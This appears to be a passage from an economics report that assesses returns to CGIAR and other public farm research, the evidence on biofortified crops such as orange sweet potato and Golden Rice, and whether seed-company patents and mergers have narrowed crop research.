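Not all the benefits belong to CGIAR. Alston and colleagues suppose that half came from other causes, such as fertiliser, and that CGIAR and the national programmes each deserve half of the rest. CGIAR's share is then a quarter:

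- $1,783 billion × 0.25 = about $446 billion
- $446 billion ÷ $59.7 billion = about 7.5

If we count only the $44.5 billion cost of the six centres that did the work, the ratio is 10. That matches the pooled studies, though Alston and colleagues acknowledge that this may be a coincidence. The ratio is proportional to the share credited, and the last two rows of this table extend their calculation to smaller shares.

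| Share of benefits credited to CGIAR | Benefits ($ billion) | Ratio to all CGIAR costs | Ratio to the six centres' costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,783 | 29.9 | 40.1 |
| 50% | 891 | 14.9 | 20.0 |
| 25% | 446 | 7.5 | 10.0 |
| 10% | 178 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 3.35% | 60 | 1.0 | 1.3 |

CGIAR would have covered its costs even if it deserved credit for only about one-thirtieth of these benefits. This calculation is a strong answer to the worry about picking winners, because it counts the costs of all the failures against the benefits of a handful of successes, but it is weaker on the worry about credit, because the one-quarter share of credit is an assumption.

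The estimate also depends heavily on a single study. Research on rice in South and South-East Asia accounts for $1,173 billion, about two-thirds of the total. Excluding those benefits but keeping the costs the same would lower the ratio from 7.5 to about 2.6. That would be too low an estimate, because rice was CGIAR's greatest success, but an error in this study would matter more than errors in the other eight combined. The two wheat studies may also count some of the same benefits twice.

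A further check uses the value of all farm productivity growth in developing countries since 1961. If public research caused half of that growth, which is again an assumption, the ratio for CGIAR and the national programmes together is about 7 to 10. This method cannot separate CGIAR's contribution from that of the national programmes.

### Who deserves the credit?

National programmes adapt the CGIAR centres' lines to local conditions. Between 1960 and 2010, public research bodies in developing countries spent $2,569 billion in present value, about 43 times as much as CGIAR. Alston and colleagues write that it is hard to find any real evidence for the common practice of splitting the credit equally between CGIAR and the national programmes.

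If credit were instead divided in proportion to spending, CGIAR would receive about 2.3% of the benefits and its benefit-cost ratio would be 0.68, a loss. Dividing the benefits of the nine projects by the cost of all public farm research in developing countries, CGIAR included, gives the same figure. This is not a fair estimate of the return either, because the costs include research on livestock, fish and forests in dozens of countries, while the benefits come from only nine projects. Even so, the benefits of those nine projects alone equalled more than two-thirds of the total cost.

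Some studies use a variety's family tree to divide the credit for it among breeders. A study of wheat gave CIMMYT, the maize and wheat centre, 85% of the credit for varieties it had crossed and 50% for national varieties with a CIMMYT parent. Overall, it credited CIMMYT with 49% of the benefits. Alston and colleagues object to rules that credit a centre for the descendants of its varieties but give no credit to the breeders of their ancestors. If CIMMYT gets part of the credit for an Indian wheat with a Mexican parent, the Japanese breeders of the short-stemmed Norin 10 should get part of the credit for the Mexican wheat. They prefer a rule that gives each earlier generation a smaller share.

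In their own studies with good records, Alston and colleagues found that careful rules of this kind cut the measured benefits considerably but left them well above the costs. They also point out that the yearly value of farm productivity growth is far greater than what all agencies together spend on farm research, so research can be a good investment even if it caused only part of that growth. This argument convincingly defends public farm research as a whole, but it is less informative about CGIAR, whose return depends on how much the national programmes could have achieved without it.

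### Slow results and missing costs

Studies can also go wrong by underestimating the long delay between research and harvest. They then count the benefits too early and may leave out older research that helped produce them. At a 5% yearly discount rate, benefits that arrive ten years later than a study assumed are worth 39% less, so a benefit-cost ratio of 10 becomes about 6.

Alston and colleagues illustrate the point with studies they regard as among the best available. One study of 34 African countries assumed fairly short delays and ignored research done in other countries and by companies. It found a ratio of 6.2 for CGIAR, even though it discounted the future at 10% a year. Another study, of 71 poor and middle-income countries, allowed for longer delays and counted research from abroad. It found an average ratio of 4 for public farm research. The studies differ in other ways too, but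 Alston and colleagues think delays and borrowed research explain much of the gap. They conclude that published ratios tend to be too high, though they cannot say by how much.

An earlier review by Raitzer (2003), which Alston and colleagues extend, accepted only studies that explained their methods clearly and made a good case that the research had caused the gains. It then compared the benefits from those studies with CGIAR's whole budget. The benefit-cost ratio ranged from 1.9 to 17.3, depending on how strictly the review applied its tests. Alston and colleagues instead included nearly every study because they feared that arbitrary exclusions could bias the sample. Benefits exceeded costs under both approaches, but the stricter one leaves much more doubt about the margin.

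These figures largely leave out environmental harm. Gollin and colleagues say their calculation omits environmental damage, along with the health benefits of more food. The studies that Alston and colleagues pool mostly value higher yields or lower costs, not the harm from polluted rivers or falling water tables. At a benefit-cost ratio of 7.5, such damage would have to cancel about 87% of the benefits before CGIAR's research became a loss, and at a ratio of 3, about two-thirds.

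The environment may also have gained. Borlaug argued that higher yields would spare land from farming. Gollin and colleagues find supporting evidence that countries that gained more from modern varieties used less land for crops than they otherwise would have. However, saving forest does not undo river pollution, and neither study estimates the net effect on the environment.

### Who paid for the estimate?

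The SoAR Foundation, an American group that campaigns for farm research, funded Alston and colleagues' work. Its stated purpose was to provide information that would encourage donors, as far as the evidence justified it. CGIAR staff supplied data, and Douglas Gollin, who had served on CGIAR's impact panel, was on the review team. One of the work's key findings is that the evidence supports at least doubling public spending on farm research.

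These ties are a reason to read the study carefully, but its arguments hold up better than its sponsorship might suggest. Alston and colleagues list the ways their own evidence probably overstates the returns. They also criticise results more favourable to the sponsor, including an unpublished estimate of more than 200 to 1 from a model at the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI), a CGIAR centre. They show the ratios for several shares of credit, so readers who disagree with the assumptions can choose others. Their confidence in doubling the budget is less well supported, because an average return of 10 on past research does not establish what the next dollar will earn, although they report no sign of falling returns so far.

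### A forecast of 33

Rosegrant, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Benefit–Cost Analysis of Increased Funding for Agricultural Research and Development*, estimate that extra spending on farm research for developing countries would bring benefits worth 33 times its cost. They use a model, also from IFPRI, of how farm output, prices and demand affect one another worldwide. In their scenario, spending runs an average of $5.2 billion a year above its expected path from 2022 to 2056. Just over half of the extra money would go to CGIAR and a quarter to national programmes. The rest would pay for faster breeding methods and a 30% rise in company research.

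By the end, farm output would be 10% higher, food prices 16% lower and hunger 35% less common than without the extra research. That research would cost $61 billion in present value and bring benefits of $2.1 trillion.

They explain the gap with Alston and colleagues by pointing to the average of 26 in the pooled studies, which they think is a better comparison than the median of about 10. In research, a few big successes make up for many failures, so a funder with a large portfolio should expect the average. This is reasonable, but the average of 26 gives a tiny project as much weight as a huge one, and a few extreme estimates, which may be errors, pull it upwards. The nine-project check adds up dollars, so large projects count for more, and with a quarter of the credit it gave 7.5 to 10.

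The two figures are also based on different discount rates, 8% a year for Rosegrant and colleagues and 5% for Alston and colleagues. At 5%, the Rosegrant forecast rises to 43, which widens the gap.

Much of the high figure comes from the model's assumption about supply. If a new variety raises every farmer's yield by 10%, the model assumes that farmers as a group would offer 10% more food at any given price. A reviewer of the paper suggested treating the change as a 10% fall in the cost of each tonne instead. This implies a smaller gain because farm output responds weakly to prices. If a 10% higher price normally brings only 3% more grain, offering 10% more at the same price is equivalent to a fall in costs of about a third. The reviewer's method lowers the ratio from 33 to 13.

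Other assumptions also raise the estimate. The paper assumes that the benefits of each piece of research peak after ten years, the sort of short delay that Alston and colleagues warn about. It also assumes that better breeding methods make public research 30% more productive and bring its results forward by five years, and that farmers' costs do not rise overall because savings on labour and land offset the cost of any extra fertiliser. Nobody can yet check how many farmers will adopt varieties that do not exist, which is one reason Alston and colleagues left forecasts out of their pool. Two of the paper's five authors worked at IFPRI. The paper's figure of 13 fits the past record much better than 33, and would still make the research an excellent investment.

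### High returns and the direction of research

A benefit-cost ratio adds up dollars regardless of who receives them, and Alston and colleagues did not measure who gained. They argue that poor people received most of the benefits because the poor grow and eat most of the staple crops. That is plausible for families who buy their food, but the total can be high even if farmers who had no suitable variety lost money. The figures also leave out gains in rich countries. According to one study they cite, wheat and rice varieties from the centres brought the United States enough benefit to cover CGIAR's entire cost.

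The ratios also cannot show whether a donor should prefer CGIAR to national programmes. Their adjusted ratios, 12.0 and 9.9, are too close to tell apart statistically, and many of the CGIAR estimates include the results of joint work with national programmes. Moving money from one to the other could reduce the return on both, because a CGIAR centre's new breeding line is worth little if no one adapts it, and many small countries could not create such lines themselves.

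High returns are good evidence that governments and donors spent too little on farm research. They are weaker evidence that the funding steered the technology, because a project could have a benefit-cost ratio of 10 for improving wheat that another funder would have improved anyway. The ratio for one programme also doesn't measure how other funders responded.

The pooled studies don't settle whether donors neglected particular crops. Research on a badly neglected crop should have paid unusually well, because the easiest improvements would still have been available. The median ratio for CGIAR's work was 19.0 for wheat, 12.0 for maize, 8.2 for root crops, 7.0 for rice and 5.6 for millet and sorghum. This ranking is weak grounds for moving money from millet to wheat, because it could easily be an accident of which projects economists studied. The middle 80% of estimates run from 2.8 to 63.4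 for wheat and from 2.7 to 37.8 for millet and sorghum. A low return on millet could also reflect how little earlier research its breeders had to build on. More work might change that, but an average of past projects can't show whether it would.

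## Can public research supply qualities that buyers cannot see?

Most of the measured gains from public breeding come from higher yields or lower costs, which farmers can see. But extra zinc or iron in wheat does not change how bread looks or tastes, and a family could eat it for years without knowing whether it helped. Economists call such a product a credence good, meaning one whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using it. The safety of an AI system is similarly hard for its buyers to check.

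Many poor families live mainly on one or two staple foods that contain few vitamins and minerals. In *Introduction of β-Carotene–Rich Orange Sweet Potato in Rural Uganda*, Hotz, Loechl and colleagues (2012) cite an estimate that vitamin A deficiency alone accounts for more than 600,000 deaths a year among children under five.

### Why nobody pays for zinc

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a farmer harvests three tonnes of wheat per hectare and sells it at $250 a tonne. A high-zinc variety yields 5% less, and traders pay the usual price for it because they cannot see the zinc, so the farmer who grows it loses $37.50 per hectare. Even if the yields were equal, the farmer would have no reason to switch, and a seed company could not charge extra for the zinc it had spent money to add. A patent would not help, because it would only stop competitors from selling the variety.

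A label could show buyers the zinc content, since laboratories can measure it. But somebody would have to test the grain and keep it separate all the way from the field to the shop. Many of the people who most need the zinc eat their own harvest or buy unlabelled grain in village markets.

### How breeders add a nutrient

HarvestPlus, a programme within CGIAR, has promoted nutritional breeding, or biofortification, since 2003. The work usually goes in this order:

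1. Nutritionists set a target, based on what people eat and what they lack.
2. Breeders find plants rich in the nutrient, often old farmers' varieties or wild relatives with poor yields, and cross them into high-yielding lines.
3. Researchers feed the crop to volunteers to check that their bodies absorb the nutrient.
4. Other researchers test whether families will grow and eat the crop.

The target is based on how much extra zinc a person would absorb. If a woman eats 300 grams of wheat a day and breeders add 12 milligrams of zinc per kilogram, she gets 3.6 milligrams more. If 90% of that survives milling and cooking, and her body absorbs a quarter of what remains, she gains about 0.8 milligrams, or roughly 40% of the 2 milligrams her body needs to absorb each day. White flour would give her less, because millers remove the outer layers of the grain, which hold much of the zinc.

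Vitamin A in sweet potato is an easier problem because its source also colours the root. Orange varieties contain a lot of beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Hotz and colleagues calculate that 100 grams of the orange sweet potato grown in one Ugandan district supplied 611 micrograms of vitamin A. A child aged one to three needs about 210 micrograms a day on average, so about 35 grams would be enough.

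### Orange sweet potato in two countries

Uganda's public breeders began selecting for beta-carotene in 1991, and the McKnight Foundation, an American charity, supported them from 1994 to 2014, according to *Tackling vitamin A deficiency with biofortified sweetpotato in sub-Saharan Africa*. Controlled feeding trials then found that eating orange sweet potato improved people's vitamin A levels. It was less clear whether farmers would replace the white and yellow varieties they knew, since Ugandan farmers had already rejected one improved variety for being too red.

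HarvestPlus tested this with similar programmes in Mozambique and Uganda between 2006 and 2009. Staff gave families free vines, taught them how to grow the crop and explained why children need vitamin A. Researchers randomly assigned villages or farmers' groups to two years of training, a cheaper version with most of the training in the first year, or a control group. De Brauw, Eozenou and colleagues (2018) compare the results in *Biofortification, Crop Adoption and Health Information*.

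| | Mozambique | Uganda |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly assigned units | 36 villages | 84 farmers' groups |
| Households growing orange sweet potato at the end, with the programme | 75–79% | 63–67% |
| Same, control group | 9% | 5% |
| Age of children studied, at the start | 6–35 months | 3–5 years |
| Increase in children's vitamin A intake due to the programme, micrograms a day | 218 | 391 |

The cheaper version of the programme worked about as well as the full one. In Uganda 71–72% of mothers in the programme could name orange sweet potato as a source of vitamin A, against 26% in the control group, but this knowledge explained little of the adoption. That finding depends on the strong assumption that no unmeasured difference between families affected both what they learned and what they planted. If the finding is right, farmers mostly took up the crop because they had good vines and liked growing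 or eating it. *Quality Seeds, Improved Varieties* cites a follow-up in Mozambique that found higher vitamin A intakes among participants three years after the programme and its free vines had ended.

The effect on children's health is less certain. Hotz and colleagues measured vitamin A in the blood of Ugandan children who had low levels at the start. Among the 472 with complete blood data, the share with low levels fell by 7.6 percentage points more than in the control group, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The difference reached significance, at 9.5 points, only in a smaller group of 396 children for whom the researchers also had other details, such as whether they had taken deworming pills. Few of the women had low levels at the start, and the researchers found no effect on them.

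A real benefit would have been hard to detect in this population. About 79% of the children showed signs of infection, which distorts the blood test, and vitamin A levels were already improving while Uganda expanded fortified cooking oil and vitamin capsules. An earlier, more intensive project in Mozambique found a clear rise in vitamin A levels in the blood, but over 70% of the children there were deficient at the start, compared with about 30% in Uganda. Several of the researchers worked at HarvestPlus or IFPRI, and HarvestPlus helped fund the study. Random assignment and a separate evaluation team reduce the risk of bias, and the researchers published the weak results along with the strong ones.

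### Iron beans and iron millet

Shoppers cannot tell from a crop's colour that it contains extra iron, so researchers first had to show that the iron reached the blood. *Improving nutrition through biofortification*, HarvestPlus's own review, describes two trials that tested this. In Rwanda, university women with low iron stores ate high-iron beans for four and a half months, and their haemoglobin and total body iron rose significantly. In Maharashtra, India, secondary-school pupils ate flat bread made from high-iron pearl millet twice a day for four months. Pupils who were iron-deficient at the start were 64% more likely to have recovered after six months.

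In both trials, the researchers chose and supplied the food. The results are good evidence that people absorb the iron, but they cannot show whether farmers would plant high-iron millet or traders would stock it.

### Putting zinc in ordinary wheat

Orange sweet potato can succeed as a separate product because families can recognise it. A mother can feed the orange root to her youngest child, and a trader can set up a stall for it, as the Ugandan project encouraged. They can't do the same with zinc wheat, because it looks like any other wheat once it leaves the field. *Quality Seeds, Improved Varieties* adds that farmers often reject a new variety if it yields less than the one it would replace.

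Breeders have therefore begun to add zinc to the high-yielding lines they already send to national programmes, an approach called mainstreaming. Farmers then choose a wheat for its yield or disease resistance and get the zinc with it. *Scaling Up at HarvestPlus* (2023), published by the Scaling Community of Practice, a network of development specialists, argues that mainstreaming can reach whole populations because everyone eats staple foods.

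Breeders who select for zinc must either accept a smaller yield gain or test more lines. Suppose they test 1,000 new lines and keep the 50 with the highest yields. If they first discard the half with the least zinc, they have to choose their 50 from 500, and the yield gain from that round falls by about 15%. To make up the loss, they could start with 2,000 lines, measure zinc in all of them and run yield trials on the 1,000 with the most, but they would then have to grow another 1,000 lines and run 2,000 zinc tests.

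This assumes that zinc and yield are unrelated. In practice, a plant that makes more starch tends to spread its zinc more thinly, so the cost is probably higher. A company has no reason to pay it, but a public centre can, and the expense is small if the lines later cover millions of hectares. Farmers and shoppers will not notice if breeders stop selecting for zinc, however, so the benefit lasts only as long as someone keeps paying for the tests. Governments can also set minimum standards, as India does for iron and zinc in new pearl millet varieties in its national trials, from both public and private breeders.

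### How many people eat these crops?

In its annual report, HarvestPlus (2025) put the number of people eating biofortified food in 2024 at 360 million. This included more than 115 million people in 23 million farm households that grew the crops, and an estimated 245 million whom the market supply could feed. A page on its website, *What if low-income rural households could get the vitamins and minerals*, gives a much higher figure for the same year, 651 million people in 13 countries.

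A change of method may explain much of the gap. Nobody counts the eaters directly. IFPRI describes a newer method in which researchers estimate the harvest from the amount of improved seed planted, then work out how much farm families eat and how many people buy the rest. HarvestPlus reports that its researchers and partners used this method to estimate that up to 293 million people ate the foods in 2023, counting only four crops in three countries. That is not far below the total of about 330 million that the annual report implies for all countries that year.

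Both totals come from the programme itself and measure how far the food has spread, not whether anyone's health improved. Traders may mix high-zinc wheat with ordinary wheat, so some people in these totals may be getting very little extra zinc. The number of varieties is more reliable. HarvestPlus's *Key Metrics 2024* lists 458 biofortified varieties of 13 crops, available to farmers in 40 countries.

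### Golden Rice

White rice contains no beta-carotene, and gene banks hold no rice plant that breeders could use to add it. Ingo Potrykus in Zurich and Peter Beyer in Freiburg used genetic engineering to add it, and in 2000 their team reported a rice with yellow grains. The Rockefeller Foundation and other public and charitable funders paid for the work. Dozens of patents covered the methods, but the companies that held them licensed them free for humanitarian use. Farmers in poor countries who earn less than $10,000 a year may grow the rice, save the seed and sell the harvest without paying a royalty.

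The donated patents removed one obstacle, but the plant needed many more years of work. The first version contained too little beta-carotene to be of much use, and scientists at the seed company Syngenta produced one with much more in 2005. In 2014 IRRI reported that its leading line yielded less than the varieties farmers already liked, so its breeders switched to another line. More than 400 opponents had also uprooted a field trial in the Philippines in 2013. GRAIN, a group that campaigns for small farmers, still celebrates this as a popular rejection of the crop.

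Each country must approve a genetically modified crop separately. Orange sweet potato avoided this because it was bred by ordinary crossing. *Agricultural Biotechnology Annual* (Corpuz, 2020) reports that regulators in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Canada had assessed Golden Rice by early 2020. The Philippines approved it as food in December 2019. In July 2021 the Philippines became the first country to let farmers grow it, and some had started planting by late 2022.

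The case then went to court:

- In October 2022 MASIPAG, a Filipino network of farmers and scientists, and Greenpeace petitioned the Supreme Court against Golden Rice and an insect-resistant eggplant. The court sent the case to the Court of Appeals.
- In April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked both permits because of what it called a lack of "full scientific certainty" about the crops' effects.
- In August 2024 it lifted a wider ban on new applications for genetically modified crops. The petitioners themselves had asked it to, the *Philippine Daily Inquirer* reported, because Filipino livestock farms depend on imported modified maize and soya.
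- The Philippine Rice Research Institute (PhilRice), which had developed the local variety with IRRI, then appealed to the Supreme Court. In December 2025 the *Manila Bulletin* reported that the ban was still in force while the court considered the appeal, and that government projects to support planting had stopped.

Critics argue that people lack vitamins because they are poor and eat too narrow a diet, so governments should raise incomes and help farmers grow more kinds of food. Vitamin A deficiency in Uganda fell sharply without any new crop, which partly supports this view. But the fall coincided with the spread of fortified oil and vitamin A capsules, which are also technical fixes, and a third of children were still not getting capsules in 2008. A staple that people grow themselves could reach some of those children, and governments can work on poverty at the same time.

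MASIPAG also warns that modified seeds leave farmers dependent on the companies that own them. That worry is reasonable for commercial seed but weak for Golden Rice, because its licence is free. The group's complaint about poor monitoring is stronger, since a regulator that approves a crop should be able to check what happens after planting. However, the court based its ruling on uncertainty and did not find that the rice was harmful. No new crop could meet a standard of full certainty.

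Supporters of Golden Rice have a good case that it is safe, but a weaker one for their estimates of the lives lost to delay. Those estimates assume that farmers would have grown the rice and families would have eaten it, and nobody has run a trial of Golden Rice like the ones in Uganda and Mozambique. Yellow grain is easy to recognise, but many people prefer white rice. Researchers at Mapúa University surveyed 333 Filipino adults about whether they intended to eat Golden Rice, though such intentions are a poor guide to what people will buy. The strongest predictors of intention were reliable information and confidence that shops would stock the rice, according to ISAAA (2026), a group that promotes biotech crops.

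Of the four links of steering, the funding link held, although Golden Rice took about twenty years to become a usable seed. The adoption link failed in court, before most farmers or shoppers could choose the rice. The fourth link also weakened when the government's support projects stopped. Modified maize, whose insect resistance earns farmers money, has spread from about 11,000 hectares to 741,000 over two decades in the same country. By the time of the ruling, many businesses already relied on modified feed, but hardly anyone relied on Golden Rice.

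PhilRice and IRRI have since engineered another rice, this one with more iron and zinc. Its developers aim for it to supply 30–50% of what young children and pregnant or breastfeeding women need, according to Davao Today (2026). In April 2026, Philippine regulators approved it for growing, and by June MASIPAG was calling for a suspension. According to ISAAA in *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026), the remaining steps are to register the variety, plant it and test whether it improves people's nutrition.

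## What do seed companies research, and has consolidation narrowed it?

Filipino farmers adopted insect-resistant maize because it earned them money, and its developers could charge for the seed every season. Companies worldwide spend billions of dollars a year on crop research, and after mergers, four of them do much of it. Critics fear the mergers will narrow this research, but companies ignored many crops long before the mergers, so a lack of competition cannot be the only reason for the neglect.

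### How seed became property

Until 1970, public institutions did most American crop breeding. Private companies mainly multiplied and sold seed of public varieties. Many farmers replanted part of their harvest, and some cleaned their grain and sold it to neighbours as seed. The exception was hybrid maize, where from the 1930s companies such as Pioneer Hi-Bred could sell new seed every year and keep the parent lines as trade secrets.

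Fuglie and MacDonald (2023), in *Expanded Intellectual Property Protections for Crop Seeds Increase Innovation and Market Power*, describe how Congress and the courts extended ownership to other crops:

- In 1970 Congress passed the Plant Variety Protection Act, which let a breeder stop others from selling seed of a new variety. Farmers could still replant their own harvest, and rival breeders could still use the variety as a parent.
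- In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled in *Diamond v. Chakrabarty*, a case about an engineered bacterium, that inventors could patent living things.
- In 1985 a patent office ruling, *Ex parte Hibberd*, made clear that this included inserted traits in crops.
- In 2001 the Supreme Court confirmed in *J.E.M. Ag Supply v. Pioneer Hi-Bred* that companies could also patent whole varieties.

Farmers cannot replant patented seed and rivals cannot breed from it without the patent owner's licence. This lets the owner earn more from its research, but it also keeps good parent plants from other breeders. Only the United States, Australia, Japan and South Korea patent new crop varieties, although Canada and members of the European Union patent inserted traits.

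The 1970 law had uneven effects, as private varieties gradually replaced public ones in soybeans but not in wheat. Patents mattered more. Companies began selling genetically modified maize, soybeans and cotton in the United States in 1996, and by 2020 American farmers grew varieties with at least one inserted trait on about 55% of their cropland. *Concentration and Competition in U.S. Agribusiness* (MacDonald, Dong and Fuglie, 2023) cites an estimate that the traits in maize and soybeans added over $5 billion a year to the American economy, of which seed companies kept 56% and farmers 44%. Kremer and Zwane cite estimates that, before patented traits, companies kept only 10% of the gains from better non-hybrid seed.

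Farmers paid for this through higher seed prices, which rose by 463% between 1990 and 2020 for the crops in which genetically modified varieties dominate, while farm commodity prices rose by 56%. Most farmers still gained, because the new seed raised yields or saved them labour, fuel and insecticide.

### Seeds that sell weedkiller

Monsanto, founded in 1901 as an American chemical company, introduced the weedkiller Roundup in 1974. Its active ingredient, glyphosate, kills most plants, including crops. In 1996 Monsanto introduced Roundup Ready soybeans, which have an inserted gene that lets them survive the spray. Farmers could then spray a whole field and kill only the weeds, so the seed and the weedkiller helped to sell each other.

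A hypothetical example shows why a company would want to own both the seed and the weedkiller. A better weedkiller-tolerant soybean would cost $25 million to develop, and farmers would plant it on a million extra hectares for one season. The seed would earn $20 a hectare and the weedkiller $10. A company that sells only seed would drop the project because it would earn just $20 million, while a company that sells both would earn $30 million and go ahead.

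The effect reverses when the seed replaces a chemical. A seed company would develop an insect-resistant seed that costs $15 million to develop and earns $20 million. If the seed also cut the company's own insecticide sales by $8 million, the company would gain only $12 million, less than the development cost, and would drop it. *Structural changes in the seed industry*, a chapter in a 2018 study by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reviews this argument and credits it to the economists Just and Hueth. Common ownership of seed and chemical businesses can therefore favour research on seeds that need a chemical over seeds that replace one. Monsanto, which led the market in modified traits, had little insecticide business to lose.

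Companies also merged to put useful genes into high-yielding varieties, because a trait is of little use to farmers in a low-yielding one. Between 1996 and 1998, Monsanto bought several seed companies, including DeKalb and Cargill's international seed business. Merging also lets companies spread the fixed costs of research and government approval over more sales.

Companies can get many of these benefits without merging. They often license traits to one another, and in 2007 Monsanto and Dow agreed to combine eight of their inserted genes in one maize seed, SmartStax. The case for common ownership may also weaken over time. In October 2025 Corteva, one of the four remaining large companies, announced a plan to separate its seed and pesticide businesses.

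### From six companies to four

In 2015, six companies dominated the world market for seeds and farm chemicals: BASF and Bayer of Germany, Syngenta of Switzerland, and Dow, DuPont and Monsanto of the United States. Three deals reduced them to four:

- Dow and DuPont merged in 2017 and in 2019 made their joint farm business a separate company, Corteva.
- ChemChina, a Chinese state-owned company, bought Syngenta in 2017 after an offer of $43 billion.
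- Bayer bought Monsanto in 2018. To win approval, it sold most of its own seed business to BASF, which had sold few seeds until then.

In 2021 Bayer sold $11.2 billion of seeds and traits, Corteva $8.4 billion, ChemChina's Syngenta Group $3.6 billion and BASF $2.0 billion. The American Antitrust Institute (2022), which campaigns for stronger competition law, notes that the four largest companies' market share more than doubled between 1994 and 2009, to 54%. In the market shares that MacDonald and colleagues collected for the United States, most of the change also came before the latest mergers.

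| Share of US seed market held by the two largest sellers | 2000–03 | 2012–15 | 2018–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maize | 47% | 71% | 72% |
| Soybeans | 42% | 61% | 66% |
| Cotton | 83% | 66% | 66% |

The last maize and soybean figures are estimates that add together the merging companies' shares from 2016–17, so they cannot show whether the merged companies later lost customers. Of the three crops, the government published shares by company only for cotton, and it stopped after 2020. The cotton data also show that leading companies can lose market share. Americot, a smaller company, grew from almost nothing in 2000–03 to 27% of the cotton area in 2018–20.

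### Where the research money goes

*The growing role of the private sector in agricultural research and development* (Fuglie, 2016) tracked 324 companies, including many that others had since bought. Their spending on farm research rose from $5.1 billion in 1990 to $15.6 billion in 2014. In 2013 they spent $9.0 billion on crop research, while CGIAR reported about $1 billion of funding to cover crops, livestock, fish, forests and policy. In 2014 Bayer, DuPont, Monsanto and Syngenta each spent more than $1 billion on crop research alone. CGIAR's funding has since shrunk, with revenue of $839 million in 2021 (CGIAR, 2022).

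The table divides the private crop total for 2014 by crop. The last column compares it with the value of each crop's harvest worldwide.

| Crop | Private research, 2014 | Research per $1,000 of harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Maize | $2,645 million | $18 |
| Vegetables and fruit | $1,774 million | $3 |
| Soybeans | $1,765 million | $23 |
| Wheat, barley, oats and rye | $1,006 million | $7 |
| Rice | $630 million | $3 |
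| Other oilseeds, such as rapeseed | $518 million | $16 |
| Cotton | $461 million | $9 |
| Sugar crops | $261 million | $4 |
| All other crops | $341 million | $1 |

Fuglie lists cassava, potatoes, sweet potatoes, bananas, plantains, coffee and cacao among the important crops that get little private research. But companies do not report their research by crop, so Fuglie divided total research spending in proportion to each crop's seed and chemical sales, which assumes that research follows sales. About two-fifths of the spending was on pesticides rather than plants.

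Field trial and patent records give a similar ranking without that assumption. Maize accounted for about 45% of American field trials of modified crops between 1985 and 2017, and soybeans for 13%. The United States issued 17,208 patents on new crop varieties between 1976 and 2021, about two-thirds of them for maize or soybeans. Wheat had 361, rice 146, oats three and peanuts two. Public breeders did much of the work on the minor crops. Between 2001 and 2021 they earned 76 of the 84 oat certificates and 75 of the 101 peanut certificates under the 1970 law, but only 79 of the 1,912 soybean certificates.

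Appropriability, a company's ability to capture the returns from its research, explains part of this pattern. According to the OECD (2018), farmers save more than 60% of the seed they use for wheat and barley, rice, and potatoes, but almost none for sugar beet. Soybean seed is as easy to save as wheat seed, but companies can forbid farmers to replant patented soybeans. Rice is a far more important food than soybeans, yet it attracts about an eighth as much private research relative to the value of the crop.

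### Eight genes and two purposes

The eight genes inserted into SmartStax maize either protect it from insects or let it survive weedkillers. These are by far the most common inserted traits. By 2009, American farmers grew crops with traits that Monsanto owned or licensed on 95% of their soybean area, 81% of their maize and 79% of their cotton.

Companies later added modified rapeseed (canola) and sugar beet, which also became common, and modified alfalfa has begun to spread. Farmers grow small areas of a few other modified crops, including papaya and squash that resist viruses and apples that do not brown. American farmers still plant wheat, rice, barley, sorghum and peanuts without inserted traits. The same companies also breed by ordinary crossing for yield, disease resistance and local conditions, so their research is broader than their inserted traits.

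Government approval is one reason for the narrow range. It takes nearly seven years on average in the United States and about five in the European Union. Estimates of the cost for one trait include $6–15 million in an academic study of maize and $35 million in an industry-funded study. To recover $35 million in one season at $8 a hectare, a company would have to sell the trait on more than four million hectares, which is more than the 3.33 million hectares of finger millet in Kremer and Zwane's calculation.

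Farmers will pay for benefits they can see, such as a weed-free field or an undamaged cob, but not for extra zinc. A nutrition trait therefore has to cover the same approval costs with much less revenue.

### Small markets or too few rivals?

A crop or a problem can go unresearched because its market is too small for anyone to earn back the cost, however many companies compete. It can also go unresearched in a concentrated market, where a project might be profitable but the few companies that could do it prefer to protect the products they already sell.

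Small markets and weak competition need different remedies. Breaking up Bayer would not create a cassava breeder, because farmers would still buy too little cassava seed to pay for one. Public or charitable money could fund that work. In a large market with too few competitors, a regulator can stop a merger, while a grant may only pay a company for research that more competition would have pushed it to do without the grant.

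Small markets and the difficulty of profiting from new varieties probably explain most of seed companies' neglect of poor countries. Companies bred very few of those countries' modern varieties even in the decades before the largest mergers. Market size matters in rich countries too. Research on French seed found more new varieties in larger markets, but not for hybrids, where breeders are already protected because farmers buy new seed each year.

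The effect of too few competitors is harder to predict. The OECD's *Theory and evidence on the potential effects of mergers* draws on work by the economist Carl Shapiro and lists several opposing effects. A merged company may do research more cheaply by combining two teams with different skills. It may also keep more of the value of its inventions, because a former rival no longer copies them. But two independent companies may try different solutions to the same problem, and a merged company may close one project because it looks like a duplicate.

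A merged company also has more existing sales to lose. Suppose a new weedkiller would cost $70 million to develop and bring in $100 million, half of it from farmers who now buy a rival's product. The developer would make $30 million. If it merged with that rival, $50 million of the new sales would replace sales the merged company already had, and the project would lose $20 million.

Mergers in other industries have had mixed effects on research. A study of 31 mergers found that research increased when the companies had complementary technologies and fell when they had similar ones, especially if they had been direct rivals. Large drug companies that merged between 1988 and 2004 spent less on research and applied for fewer patents than comparable companies that did not merge. The seed mergers involved both complementary and competing businesses. Bayer, for example, sold mainly chemicals and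 Monsanto mainly seeds, but they competed in cotton, soybeans and vegetables.

### The OECD's test

The OECD's *New evidence on the effects of concentration in seed markets* provides the most direct test of whether concentrated seed markets produce less innovation. It used market shares from a commercial database, treated each crop in each country as a separate market (such as maize in France), and measured innovation by the number of new varieties.

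A company cannot sell seed of a variety in the European Union until at least one member country has put the variety on its national list. The country first tests whether the variety is distinct and uniform and, for farm crops, whether it is worth growing. The OECD based its count on these lists, taking the typical number of new listings per year in each market from 2013 to 2017. Across the Union, this came to about 2,300 a year, including 737 of maize and about 40 of soybeans.

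The OECD then compared 52 markets, allowing for differences between crops and between countries. It measured concentration by the combined share of the four largest companies and by an index that adds up the squares of all the companies' shares. It found no strong evidence that concentration harmed innovation. It also tested whether innovation was highest at a middle level of concentration, as some economists expect, and got contradictory results. Market size had a much clearer effect. A market 1% larger had about 0.4–0.5% more new varieties.

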